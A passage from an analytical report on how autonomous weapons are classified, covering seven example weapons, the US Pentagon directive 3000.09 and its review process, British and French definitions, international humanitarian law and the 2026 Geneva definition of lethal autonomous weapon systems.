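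Three details make the classification less certain. First, the TFL-1 has a manual mode, a mode for AI guidance and a third mode in which a neural network handles vehicles, but the published description doesn't specify whether that network only helps to hold the lock or also proposes targets. Second, a lock can slip to a target nobody chose, for example if smoke hides a marked truck and the software picks up a similar one behind it. Third, a lock doesn't limit where the target is hit, and the operator can change the aim point only until the link fails. At 100 km/h a drone needs 36 seconds to cover 1 km, and in that time a car moving at 80 km/h travels 800 meters, perhaps from an open road into a village.

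More spectacular attacks are harder to classify. Ukraine says that some drones in Operation Spiderweb, its June 2025 strike on Russian air bases, used AI to continue to their targets after losing contact. *Price of record-breaking Ukraine AI FPV drone slashed to $500* (Amir, 2026) covers the Vyriy 15, which has a similar guidance system and reportedly hit Russian supplies 110 km away. Even if the report is true, the distance doesn't show whether the operator still had a link at the end. Ukrainian specialists have also identified a Russian drone, the V2U, which has a range of up to 100 km and can navigate with some autonomy, though that doesn't mean it finds its own targets. As A News noted in November 2026, public information often doesn't establish how far people were involved in a particular attack.

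### The collaborative combat aircraft

In June 2026 the US Air Force awarded production contracts for two uncrewed wingmen, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A. It expects to buy more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade, according to Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026). An operator gives each aircraft its tasks, and software flies it.

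In July, the Air Force said that the Collaborative Combat Aircraft "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator decides whether to release one (DVIDS, *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, 2026). In the same announcement, General Dale White, who oversees the Pentagon's critical major weapons programs, said that the aircraft could "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

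The two statements are compatible if the operator approves a particular target and the aircraft then gets into position, passes data to the missile and launches it. White's words could also describe a pilot who sets an area and a type of target and lets the software fire at whatever fits. That would contradict the first statement, so the narrower reading is more likely. Even under that reading, it is unclear how long an approval lasts. An operator might approve an attack on an approaching aircraft that then turns back before the missile is launched. The Air Force also said the operator keeps command "at all times", but the announcement doesn't cover what happens to an approved attack if the radio link fails.

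Both designs have fired a missile. Anduril described the YFQ-44A's July test as an end-to-end strike on a simulated target beyond line of sight. An Air Force spokesperson said the missile was inert and the target digital (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*). The YFQ-42A fired the same type of missile, the radar-homing AIM-120, in November. It also aimed at a digital target and was the first of these aircraft to launch a missile from an internal bay, according to Indian Defense News' *Collaborative Combat Aircraft History* (2026). The Air Force planned to send both designs to the Emerald Flag exercise in December.

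The tests show that each aircraft can carry and launch a missile. They show little about how well either one recognizes an enemy, because there was no real aircraft for it to find or confuse with another. Neither design has been used in combat.

The software is also unsettled. Six companies are eligible to supply it, and three of them have begun competing against each other. Military Times reports that the Air Force plans to name a main supplier for the first batch by summer 2027, but can license software from any of the six over six years. A government-owned architecture is meant to let the Air Force move programs from one aircraft to another. Two identical jets could therefore run software of very different complexity, so anyone rating them would have to specify the software version as well as the aircraft.

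### The seven side by side

In the table, "M" marks an entry that depends on the mode or phase of use, and "?" marks an uncertain entry. The loop position refers to the decision about what to attack.

| Weapon | FY2011 level | Loop position | Task automated | Complexity | Operating limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mine | None fits | Out | Detonation, which also settles who is hit | Fixed trigger | One spot; often no time limit (M); anyone who sets it off |
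| Radar-homing air-to-air missile | 2 (?) | In | Homing on the target | Rules | About a minute or two; what the seeker can see |
| Phalanx | 3 (?) | In or on (M) | Everything from detection to firing | Rules | Close to the ship; approaching objects within speed limits |
| Harpy (original) | 4 (?) | Out | Search, selection and attack | Rules | Preset area; a few hours; listed radar signals |
| MQ-9 Reaper | 1 to 2 (M) | In | Routine flying | Rules | Set by people throughout the mission |
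| Ukrainian drone with target lock | 1, then 2 (M) | In (?) | Steering for the last few hundred meters | Learned recognition (M) | Seconds; one marked object, wherever it goes |
| Collaborative combat aircraft | 3 (?) | In, according to the Air Force | Flying, some tactics and the launch sequence | Planning, probably with learned parts (?) | Set by the pilot; details not public (?) |

The roadmap levels are the least certain entries because the Pentagon wrote them for unmanned vehicles, and they apply to a missile or a gun only by analogy. A homing missile comes closest to level 2, since a person hands over one low-level function by firing it. The Phalanx fits level 3 in both modes because the gun starts tracking and aiming by itself even when an operator has to approve the shot.

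The Harpy is rated level 4, "fully autonomous," mostly by elimination. Level 3 requires a supervisor who can also start actions, and the Harpy has none. Level 4 requires a machine that turns goals into tasks, which the Harpy does only in the limited sense that it follows a search pattern and a list of signals. The Department of Defense also reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that pursue a goal in unpredictable situations, and it is doubtful that the Harpy is autonomous at all by that definition.

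### Where the schemes disagree

The mine ranks at or near the top for independence and last for complexity, while the collaborative combat aircraft ranks near the bottom for independence and near the top for complexity. Neither ranking matches the danger to civilians very well. The mine harms people long after a war because its one simple rule has no time limit, and only the column for operating limits shows this.

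Phalanx and the collaborative combat aircraft are also both at level 3 on the roadmap's scale, even though Phalanx can fire without approval and the aircraft, according to the Air Force, cannot. A buyer who read only the level would miss this difference, which would probably matter more than any other to the officials who have to approve the weapon.

The Reaper and the Ukrainian drone look similar in the first two columns, since both are at levels 1 to 2 and a person chooses the target for both. But when the radio link fails, the Reaper flies a preset route with its missiles still aboard, while the drone carries on and attacks. No column records this difference. An assessor could add one for what the weapon does when it loses contact, which would also help with the collaborative combat aircraft.

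The Harpy and the homing missile are alike in most respects. Both run on rules, look for a type of signal and destroy themselves in the attack, and nobody can recall either one. The main difference is that a person chose the missile's target, while the Harpy chooses its own. Scharre and Horowitz make the comparison more exact with the HARM, an American missile that also attacks radars:

Harpy: 500 km / 185 km/h = 2.7 hours

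HARM: 90 km / 1,200 km/h = 4.5 minutes

These flight times are maximum ranges divided by top speeds. The Harpy can stay in the air about 36 times as long as the HARM, which gives it time to search. The HARM will probably miss unless someone aims it at a known radar. Scharre and Horowitz add that a loitering munition's sensor and software may be no more sophisticated than a homing missile's. The category therefore depends on flight time, search area and how crews use the weapon.

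Some critics reply that a homing missile also selects its target, because its seeker picks one signal from all those it detects. Scharre and Horowitz answer that, by this definition, autonomous weapons would have existed for almost three-quarters of a century, and the whole debate would be "a lot of fuss for nothing". This shows only that the critics' definition is inconvenient. Scharre and Horowitz have a stronger argument, which distinguishes choosing a particular object from choosing a kind of object, but crews can use missiles in ways that make even this distinction unclear. Air forces have fired HARMs ahead of a raid at places where they expected a radar to switch on, which is closer to how people use a Harpy, though it lasts minutes instead of hours.

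By the same test, the Ukrainian drone is closer to the oldest homing weapons than to the Harpy. Scharre and Horowitz call the German Wren torpedo of the Second World War the first guided munition. After a submarine crew fired it at a ship, it ran straight for 400 meters, then homed in on the noise of the propeller. The drone uses a camera and software instead, but a person still picks the target first. If the software could search for target vehicles by itself after losing the link, the drone would move to the Harpy's place in the loop column. That change might require only a software update to drones that brigades already own.

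## National rules that turn on the category

In the United States, a weapon may need approval from three of the Pentagon's most senior officials before full development begins, depending on who or what selects the target. Britain and France have also set official limits on autonomous weapons, but those limits allow almost every existing weapon.

### What the American directive covers

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, amended it in May 2017 and replaced it in January 2023. An official quoted by DoD ManTech, a Pentagon manufacturing program, called the 2023 version "a clarification, not a major change". Some of the new wording matters, however. The 2012 version covered guided munitions that can "independently select and discriminate targets", while the current text refers to "automated target selection". The newer phrase doesn't suggest that the machine has to judge anything.

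The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines three categories. Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system can do the same, but its operators can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

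Under the glossary's definition, a particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not. An operator who tells a munition to attack any tank of a certain model has therefore not selected a target, however precisely the software can recognize that model. As with Scharre and Horowitz's target groups, the definition does not limit how large or scattered a formation can be.

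The directive does not apply to mines, unguided munitions, cyber tools, unarmed vehicles, or munitions that an operator steers by laser or wire.

### The decision path

For any other weapon, officials can work through the following questions:

1. *Does the service intend the weapon to engage only targets or specific groups that an operator has selected?* If so, it is semi-autonomous and goes through the ordinary acquisition process.
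2. *Does an earlier senior approval cover it?* A variant needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially.
3. *Can an operator override it, and does it defend people against a fast or massed attack?* A supervised weapon is exempt if it engages equipment, such as incoming missiles, to protect a crewed vehicle or an occupied base from "time-critical or saturation attacks". A saturation attack sends more missiles at once than a crew could handle one by one.
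4. *Can an operator override it, and does it defend deployed unmanned vehicles or vessels?* Such a weapon is also exempt if it engages only equipment.
5. *Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment?* A jammer could qualify even without supervision.
6. If none of these exemptions applies, senior officials must review the weapon twice.

The exemption for defending unmanned vehicles is looser than the one for defending people because it doesn't require the attack to be time-critical or massed. On paper, a supervised gun may therefore be used in more situations to protect an unmanned boat than to protect a crewed ship. Both exemptions allow only "materiel" targets, meaning military equipment. This rules out targeting people directly, but the directive doesn't address military equipment with people inside, such as a crewed aircraft.

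The two reviews involve slightly different officials:

| Review | Who must approve | Main things they verify |
|---|---|---|
| Before formal development | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The design allows appropriate human judgment, keeps attacks within the intended time and area, and accounts for risks to anyone who isn't a target; test plans and a preliminary legal review exist |
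| Before fielding | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The weapon, its controls and its operators' training have shown in practice what the plans promised; a final legal review is complete |

For the largest programs, formal development begins at "Milestone B", when the Pentagon commits to full engineering work. For smaller ones, it begins after the preliminary design review. Fielding means operational use and excludes tests, exercises and experiments. A laboratory can therefore build and test-fire a prototype autonomous weapon before any senior official reviews it. The reviewers then have some evidence to work from, but the service has already spent money on the weapon and may not want to give it up.

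Any of the four officials involved can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. The waiver clause doesn't cover the directive's separate rules on testing and legal review. ETO AGORA, a database of AI legislation, includes a provision requiring the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver within 30 days, with the reasons and expected duration.

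### Two munitions with one difference

Suppose the Army wants to buy two loitering munitions with the same airframe, camera, warhead and tank-recognition software. With munition A, the operator watches the video and picks one tank, and the munition homes in on it. With munition B, the operator draws a box of 20 square kilometers on a map, chooses a model of tank from a list and launches the munition, which attacks the first match it finds.

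| Question | Munition A | Munition B |
|---|---|---|
| Does the directive apply? | Yes | Yes |
| Who selects the target? | The operator | The munition, since a model of tank isn't a specific target group |
| Category | Semi-autonomous | Autonomous |
| Does an exemption apply? | Yes, the one for semi-autonomous weapons | No, because it attacks with lethal force and defends nothing |
| Senior reviews | None | Two |
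| Testing, legal review, room for human judgment | Required | Required |

If B's operator had an abort button, B would be an operator-supervised weapon, but it would still need the reviews, because supervised weapons are exempt only when used for defense.

The Army would need senior approval for a munition that had both modes, because the rule covers such weapons. A later software update that let A work like B would also need approval, because it would modify a weapon that wasn't autonomous before. Commanders need the same approval to use or modify a weapon in a way the exemptions don't cover.

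A semi-autonomous weapon is one *intended* to engage only selected targets, so software that could do more doesn't by itself determine the weapon's category. The military service running the program normally makes the first classification and must document it. A working group of officials from across the Pentagon advises on whether a weapon needs review, but only when a service asks.

The line also blurs if A has to fly out of camera range before it locks on. The directive counts such munitions as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that "maximize the probability" that only the selected targets are in view when the seeker switches on. Suppose a scout reports a tank 15 km away and the operator launches A at 150 km/h. The flight takes six minutes, in which a tank moving at 40 km/h could travel 4 km in any direction. The possible area is then

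π × 4² ≈ 50 square kilometers

That is two and a half times the size of B's box. If A searched all of it and attacked the first tank it recognized, it would behave much like B, even though a person had a particular tank in mind. The directive gives no minimum probability, so the matter depends on the crew's tactics and what the reviewers will accept.

### The seven weapons under the directive

The Pentagon doesn't publish its classifications. *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (DefenseScoop, 2023) reports that a spokesperson, asked about the review process, declined to comment on any particular weapon. The classifications below apply the text of Directive 3000.09 to the seven weapons compared earlier, as if the US military were buying all of them now.

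| Weapon | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mine | Outside the directive |
| Radar-homing air-to-air missile | Semi-autonomous if tactics keep other aircraft out of the seeker's view; no senior review |
| Phalanx, firing by itself | Operator-supervised; exempt as defense of a crewed ship |
| Harpy (original) | Autonomous; two senior reviews |
| MQ-9 Reaper | Semi-autonomous; no senior review |
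| Ukrainian drone with target lock | Semi-autonomous; no senior review |
| Collaborative combat aircraft | Semi-autonomous if the operator approves each target; two reviews if the operator sets only an area and a type of target |

Only the Harpy clearly needs senior approval. The mine does not need it because the Pentagon handles mines under a separate policy, and Phalanx does not need it because of what it defends. It is unclear which procedure applies to the collaborative combat aircraft because the Air Force's statements about "pilot-defined parameters" are ambiguous.

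### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive requires weapons in every category to be designed so that their users can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they apply force, but it doesn't define the phrase. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) criticized the Pentagon for leaving the phrase as ambiguous as before, and the Arms Control Association made the same complaint.

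An American paper for the Geneva talks in 2018 gave the fullest official explanation. It called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right amount of judgment can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. It also said the phrase doesn't require manual control, since people can exercise judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon. Munition B could comply under that reading, because its operator never sees the tank but does choose the box and the target type, presumably after finding out who else is in the area.

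Related requirements in the directive partly explain the phrase. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or request further instructions. Operators need training and controls they can understand. Operating limits therefore affect whether officials should approve a weapon, even though they don't determine its category. But it would be hard to prove that a weapon allowed too little judgment, because the directive sets no minimum.

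The directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop, though news reports have sometimes described it in those ways. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop in 2023 that its purpose was to ensure the department could develop and field such weapons safely and lawfully if it needed them. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), some defense leaders have said that the United States may have to build them if its competitors do. The directive binds only the Defense Department. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* notes that it doesn't apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad, or to police and border agencies.

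Numbered levels would be a poor fit for these rules. Phalanx and munition B with an abort button could have the same level of supervision, but only B needs senior review, because the two weapons have different jobs. The directive's rules depend on who selects the target, whether anyone can stop the weapon and what the weapon is for, and a single number would merge all three. The later scheme by Scharre and Horowitz, with its separate dimensions, follows a similar logic. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original directive, annotated the new text in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023).

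### Where the directive stood in late 2026

The 2023 version was still in force in June 2026, and no official document shows that the Pentagon amended or replaced it in 2025. On June 5, 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, by September 3, and annual reviews after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive since then. There is also no public record of a waiver, but one could exist because the Pentagon is silent about individual weapons.

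The memorandum gives little idea of what the revision should contain. It calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command" and defines terms such as "controllability" and "steerability", but it doesn't define an autonomous weapon or mention human judgment over the use of force. A week later, Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if a new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026). He warned of friendly fire and civilian harm, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

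NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 without announcing it. The doctrine predicts a shift from systems in which a human starts each action to ones in which AI does so "with human monitoring", and says future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. Doctrine doesn't override the directive, so a completely autonomous weapon would still need senior review unless it qualified for an exemption.

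Congress was also considering changes. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House version of the 2027 defense bill would extend the directive to mission planning. The directive doesn't currently cover software that lists targets for officers to approve, because such software isn't a weapon system, though it may influence far more attacks than munition B would. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a more detailed Senate version and says its passage was uncertain.

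Written principles also don't guarantee that weapons programs will follow them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said that their project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's responsible-AI tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office that helps teach those tenets had filled only three of its 10 positions. Some of the projects were at an early stage and some weren't weapons, so the survey doesn't measure compliance with the directive. But the directive requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the Pentagon's responsible-AI strategy, so weapons programs need people who know what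 that strategy involves.

### "Fully autonomous weapons" as a contract term

In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, came into dispute over fully autonomous weapon systems. Defense Secretary Hegseth had ordered the department on January 9 to change its terms for AI vendors, and the department wanted companies to allow their models to be used for "all lawful purposes". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Anthropic refused to let Claude be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapon systems. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that such weapons might prove critical to national defense but that today's leading models were "simply not reliable enough" to power them.

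The two positions conflict because American policy doesn't prohibit autonomous weapons. "All lawful purposes" would therefore include an autonomous weapon that had passed its reviews, while Anthropic wanted a limit that the Pentagon's own rules don't contain. The limit was hypothetical at the time, since the Congressional Research Service found no public evidence that the department used any frontier model inside an autonomous weapon.

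Anthropic's public definition comes from Amodei's statement of February 2026, which described fully autonomous weapons as those that take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets. He contrasted them with the "partially autonomous" weapons in use in Ukraine, which he supported. No fuller contractual definition appears to be public. Amodei's definition covers munition B and excludes munition A, but it is unclear whether it covers B with an abort button. That weapon is autonomous under the directive because it selects its own targets, but it may not be *fully* autonomous under Amodei's wording because a supervisor is still on the loop.

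OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February and published some of the wording, which bars the company's AI from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. This clause may rule out very little, because the 2023 directive requires room for human *judgment*, which the United States said in 2018 needn't mean control. OpenAI said that the contract refers to the policies as they stood at signing, so a later rewrite of the directive wouldn't loosen the terms.

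Trump tried to stop federal agencies from using Anthropic's Claude, Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). By October an appeals court had upheld the blacklisting, according to a headline published alongside C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

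The June memorandum makes similar limits harder for other companies to obtain. It tells agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can "prevent use of" an AI system that the military depends on. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, to the extent the law allows, with exceptions of up to a year. A cautious contracting officer might treat a promise not to use software in a certain weapon as forbidden, along with a switch that turns the software off, even though the two are different. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the existing definitions instead of starting again. If an update defined "fully autonomous", both sides of a contract would at least know what they were refusing or accepting.

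### The British and French lines

British drone doctrine of August 2017 defined autonomy much more narrowly than the American directive. It kept the 2012 test, under which an autonomous system must understand "higher-level intent", so a weapon that only followed rules counted as automated even if it selected and attacked targets by itself. The Ministry of Defence acknowledged that no fully autonomous weapons in this sense existed and said that Britain did not intend to develop them.

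A House of Lords committee on AI objected in 2018 that the definition differed from those of most other governments, and asked the ministry to change it. The ministry declined at first, but in a June 2022 policy paper on AI in defense, it based its position on human involvement instead of machine understanding. Britain now opposes weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", which can be live supervision or limits that people set beforehand.

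The 2022 policy replaced the old test without giving a new definition of an autonomous weapon. Another Lords committee asked for one in 2023, and the government refused, partly because countries had not agreed on a definition. The newer test is better in one respect, because it applies to weapons that exist. But like the American phrase, it depends on an adjective that officials interpret case by case.

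France divides autonomous lethal weapons into two categories. In 2021, its defense ethics committee described *fully* autonomous lethal weapons as systems that can change their own operating rules beyond a set framework and act without military commanders assessing the situation. France has renounced these. In a *partially* autonomous lethal weapon, commanders assess the situation and then assign tasks to the machine, within limits of time, place and purpose. The tasks can include identifying and engaging targets. France allows such weapons if they have safeguards that keep commanders in charge.

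Three weapons show how far apart the lines are. The entries are readings of the definitions, not official rulings.

| Weapon | United States, 2023 | Britain, 2017 | Britain, 2022 | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, firing by itself | Autonomous, exempt from senior review | Automated | Acceptable if the crew's supervision is adequate | Partially autonomous |
| Harpy | Autonomous, two senior reviews | Automated | Depends on whether its preset limits are enough | Probably partially autonomous |
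| Hypothetical munition that rewrites its own target list in flight | Autonomous, two senior reviews | Automated, unless it understands intent | Probably unacceptable | Fully autonomous, if it also escapes its commander's limits |

### Whether a narrow definition is a way to deny having the weapons

Critics say that a demanding definition lets a government renounce autonomous weapons without giving anything up. In 2017 Britain could truthfully say that it had no autonomous weapons under its own definition, although the Royal Navy has Phalanx guns that can fire without approval. Its promise not to develop any covered only machines that nobody knew how to build. A French promise not to build weapons that escape their commanders' limits is also easy to keep, because no competent army would want such weapons.

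Defenders of narrow definitions reply that a broad one has a drawback too. If Phalanx counts as an autonomous weapon, few navies will agree to give up autonomous weapons, and a ban that might have stopped something worse will fail. A narrow promise can also become valuable later. Software that revises its own rules is much closer to practical use than it was in 2017, and France has already said it won't let such software choose targets outside a commander's framework. Both countries must also check any new weapon against international law, even if their policies on autonomy permit it.

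The reply works better for France than for Britain in 2017, because France set conditions for the weapons it still allows. British doctrine gave only a general assurance that people would always control the country's weapons, and critics wanted that assurance explained.

A broad definition doesn't prevent denials, however. In June 2026 a Pentagon official responded to the Bloomberg story by saying that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets" and that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. But Phalanx selects and strikes targets by itself in one of its modes, which makes it an autonomous weapon under the directive. The official may have meant that a gun running on simple rules isn't "AI", or that shooting down a missile isn't a "critical operational decision". Either explanation would make the statement true, but a reader unfamiliar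 with the directive would think that the United States had no autonomous weapons.

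## International law and the definition negotiated in Geneva

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, has no levels of autonomy. It binds the people who plan, order and carry out attacks, and lawyers apply it to a weapon as its users expect to use it. Four sets of rules in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a treaty of 1977, matter most here:

- *Distinction.* Attackers may aim only at fighters and military objectives. They may not use a weapon that they can't direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects they can't limit.
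- *Proportionality.* They may not attack if they expect harm to civilians that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.
- *Precautions.* They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and tactics that reduce civilian harm, and cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is protected or the harm would be excessive.
- *Weapons review.* Under Article 36, a state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

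The United States, Israel, India and Türkiye haven't joined the protocol. Many of its rules bind them anyway as customary law, but it is disputed whether the Article 36 review requirement does. The United States reviews new weapons under its own policy, including Directive 3000.09.

### Which legal question each dimension affects

| Dimension | Main legal question |
|---|---|
| Human's role | Who verifies the target, and can anyone suspend the attack? |
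| Machine complexity | Could users and reviewers foresee what the weapon would do? |
| Operating limits | What might the weapon hit, and how many civilians would be nearby? |
| Task | Is the function part of an attack, and is the target a person or an object? |

The human's role mainly affects precautions. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Aurel Sari, a law professor at the University of Exeter, splits the duty to verify a target into four tasks: gathering information, checking its reliability, deciding whether that type of object is a lawful target, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the intended target. If an operator picks the target, people can finish all four before launch. The users of a Harpy can decide beforehand that hostile radars are lawful targets, but the munition performs most of the other tasks after launch. The last task matters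 because, as Sari points out, people can know that rocket launchers are lawful targets without knowing whether the vehicle a sensor has found is a launcher or an ice-cream van.

Lawyers disagree about whether a machine may verify that a target is lawful. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that only humans can make the legal judgments, so users must satisfy themselves, when they activate the weapon, that every strike it might make would be lawful. Sari replies that nobody can classify an object the weapon hasn't found yet. He argues that the ICRC's view, taken literally, would make every autonomous weapon unlawful, which the ICRC doesn't claim. He would let machines do some of the verification if their users can predict how they will do it and account for the result afterwards.

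Sari's argument is strong when a weapon is used on a busy road and weaker when it is used where everything that could match the target profile is military. Users in the second case may already have done everything feasible before launch, and the final match adds little. This is why the ICRC wants tight limits on where and for how long such weapons operate.

Proportionality is harder to delegate to a weapon than verification, because it requires weighing civilian harm against military advantage. Sari's Lieber Institute post describes three options. The weapon could return the decision to a person, which slows the attack. Software could make the judgment, though this is widely thought to be beyond current systems. Or engineers could program the weapon to break off the attack whenever it might harm civilians or their property. The third option is technically the easiest, but the weapon would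 break off often, since even expected damage to a shop calls for a proportionality judgment.

The law doesn't require every weapon to be recallable. Artillery crews can't recall a shell, but it lands within a minute or two, whereas much more can change while a munition searches for hours. An operator who sees a school bus pull up beside the target must abort if possible, but this duty to suspend has little effect if the operator has no camera and can't see the bus. The duty to choose weapons that reduce civilian harm then becomes more important, because it may require the attacker to use a version with a camera and an abort button if one is available.

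Complexity affects whether people can foresee a weapon's effects, both before an attack and in an Article 36 review. Reviewers assess a particular version of the software, so their conclusion may no longer hold if the weapon keeps learning in service. Complexity alone doesn't make a weapon unlawful, and even a simple weapon, such as a mine on a public road, can have effects that people can't adequately foresee.

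Operating limits most directly affect distinction and proportionality, since they largely determine who and what will be near the weapon when it strikes. The UN expert group on autonomous weapons supported such limits three years before it agreed on a definition. In its 2023 report, the group said that states should limit the types of target and the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

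### One munition at sea and in a town

Suppose a navy and an army buy the same loitering munition. Its users draw a search area on a map, load the shape of one target type and launch the munition. It searches for up to 40 minutes, dives at the first match and can't be recalled. The navy loads the shape of an enemy missile boat and sends the munition over open sea. The army loads the shape of a truck the enemy uses and sends the munition over a town.

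| Question | Missile boats in open sea | Trucks in a town |
|---|---|---|
| Is this type of object a lawful target? | Yes, a warship is military by nature | Only if the particular truck is military, and civilians may drive the same model |
| Can the users find out who else is there? | Mostly, with radar and ships' identification signals | Only roughly, and traffic changes by the minute |
| Who might the blast harm? | Rarely anyone but the crew | People in the street and in nearby buildings |
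| Could the target become protected before the strike? | Yes, if the crew surrenders | Yes, and the truck might also pick up civilians or return to civilian use |
| Likely legal result | Lawful if the users keep watching the area up to launch | Unlawful unless nearly all civilians have left and only the army uses such trucks |

The third row can be put roughly into numbers. If the blast endangers anyone within 15 meters, and 2,000 people per square kilometer are out on the streets, the average number in danger is

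π × 0.015² × 2,000 ≈ 1.4 people

With that average, there could be nobody in most places and 40 people at a bus stop. Proportionality depends on the harm expected from a particular attack, and the soldiers who launch the munition don't know which street it will strike. The military advantage is also smaller, because a truck is usually worth less to the enemy than a missile boat.

The written rules for land and sea also differ slightly, though less than the surroundings do. Most of the protocol's detailed rules on attacks concern harm to civilians on land. For operations at sea, it requires "all reasonable precautions", and the customary law of naval warfare also applies.

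The two uses would get the same ratings for the human's role and the machine's complexity under every scheme in the earlier sections. Only a separate record of the operating limits would show why one is probably lawful and the other isn't. The weapons reviewers could therefore approve the munition for use at sea and prohibit its use in populated areas. But the navy would have a similar problem to the army's if it sent the munition into a strait full of fishing boats that resembled the target.

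### The wording of September 2026

The definition comes from the Group of Governmental Experts set up under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The 1980 convention has 128 member states and restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus. The group met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026, and its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, collected proposals in a draft known as the rolling text. On the last day he stopped the clock, a diplomatic custom that lets a meeting run past its deadline. The report's official adoption date is therefore September 4, although the talks ended early on September 5.

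Paragraph 25 of the report contains the definition, which the group calls a "characterization". As Lundgren and Wood quote it, a lethal autonomous weapon system is one that

- is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target"
- can do this "without intervention by a human being operating the system"
- can do it "in a way that results in loss of life".

Three subparagraphs qualify the definition. Under the first, a weapon can still meet the definition if people set the characteristics of its targets beforehand, but not if they have determined the specific target or "specific group of targets". Under the second, using a weapon in ways that don't kill anyone doesn't take it out of the definition. The third leaves states free to reach a different understanding later.

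Before the group adopted the paragraph, in den Bosch read out how to interpret it. According to an unofficial, machine-generated United Nations transcript, he said the words "is capable of" apply to everything after them. A weapon's purpose or primary function doesn't matter, and the group had considered and rejected proposals based on either.

### The disputes over three terms

The group's mandate uses the word "lethal", but the law of armed conflict has no such category and also protects civilians from injury and their property from attack. Panama made this point in the final week, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another machine transcript. South Korea wanted the main sentence to mention lethal force, while Ireland thought that would upset a compromise. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wanted to remove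 the word altogether.

The final text requires only that the weapon be capable of causing loss of life. Lundgren and Wood think this makes the definition far too broad, because a system that attacks only objects can still kill people, for example when debris from an intercepted missile falls on a town. They are right that it is broad, but the definition would cover few weapons if states excluded everything that might only damage objects. A narrower test would also encourage governments to describe their weapons as anti-equipment systems.

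In November 2024, the draft definition covered systems that "identify and/or select" a target, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). The chair dropped "identify" in May 2025 and restored it that December, in the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025). Including "identify" matters because the final definition joins the three verbs with "and". A government could have an operator confirm that some objects on a screen are tanks, let the machine choose which to attack, and claim that the definition doesn't cover the system because a human did the identifying.

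Sari wanted the group to return to "select and engage" and treat identification as part of selection. He argues that people and machines always share the work of identifying targets, even if people only build the target profile. His wording would have been simpler, but the group's phrase "is capable of" closes part of the loophole, because it covers a weapon that could identify the tanks by itself even when an operator identifies them instead.

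*Human intervention* was the hardest of the three because almost every weapon has some human input. The December 2025 draft referred to a human operator's intervention "in the execution of these tasks", while the final version refers to a human being operating the system. The practical question was how specifically a person must choose the target for a weapon to fall outside the definition.

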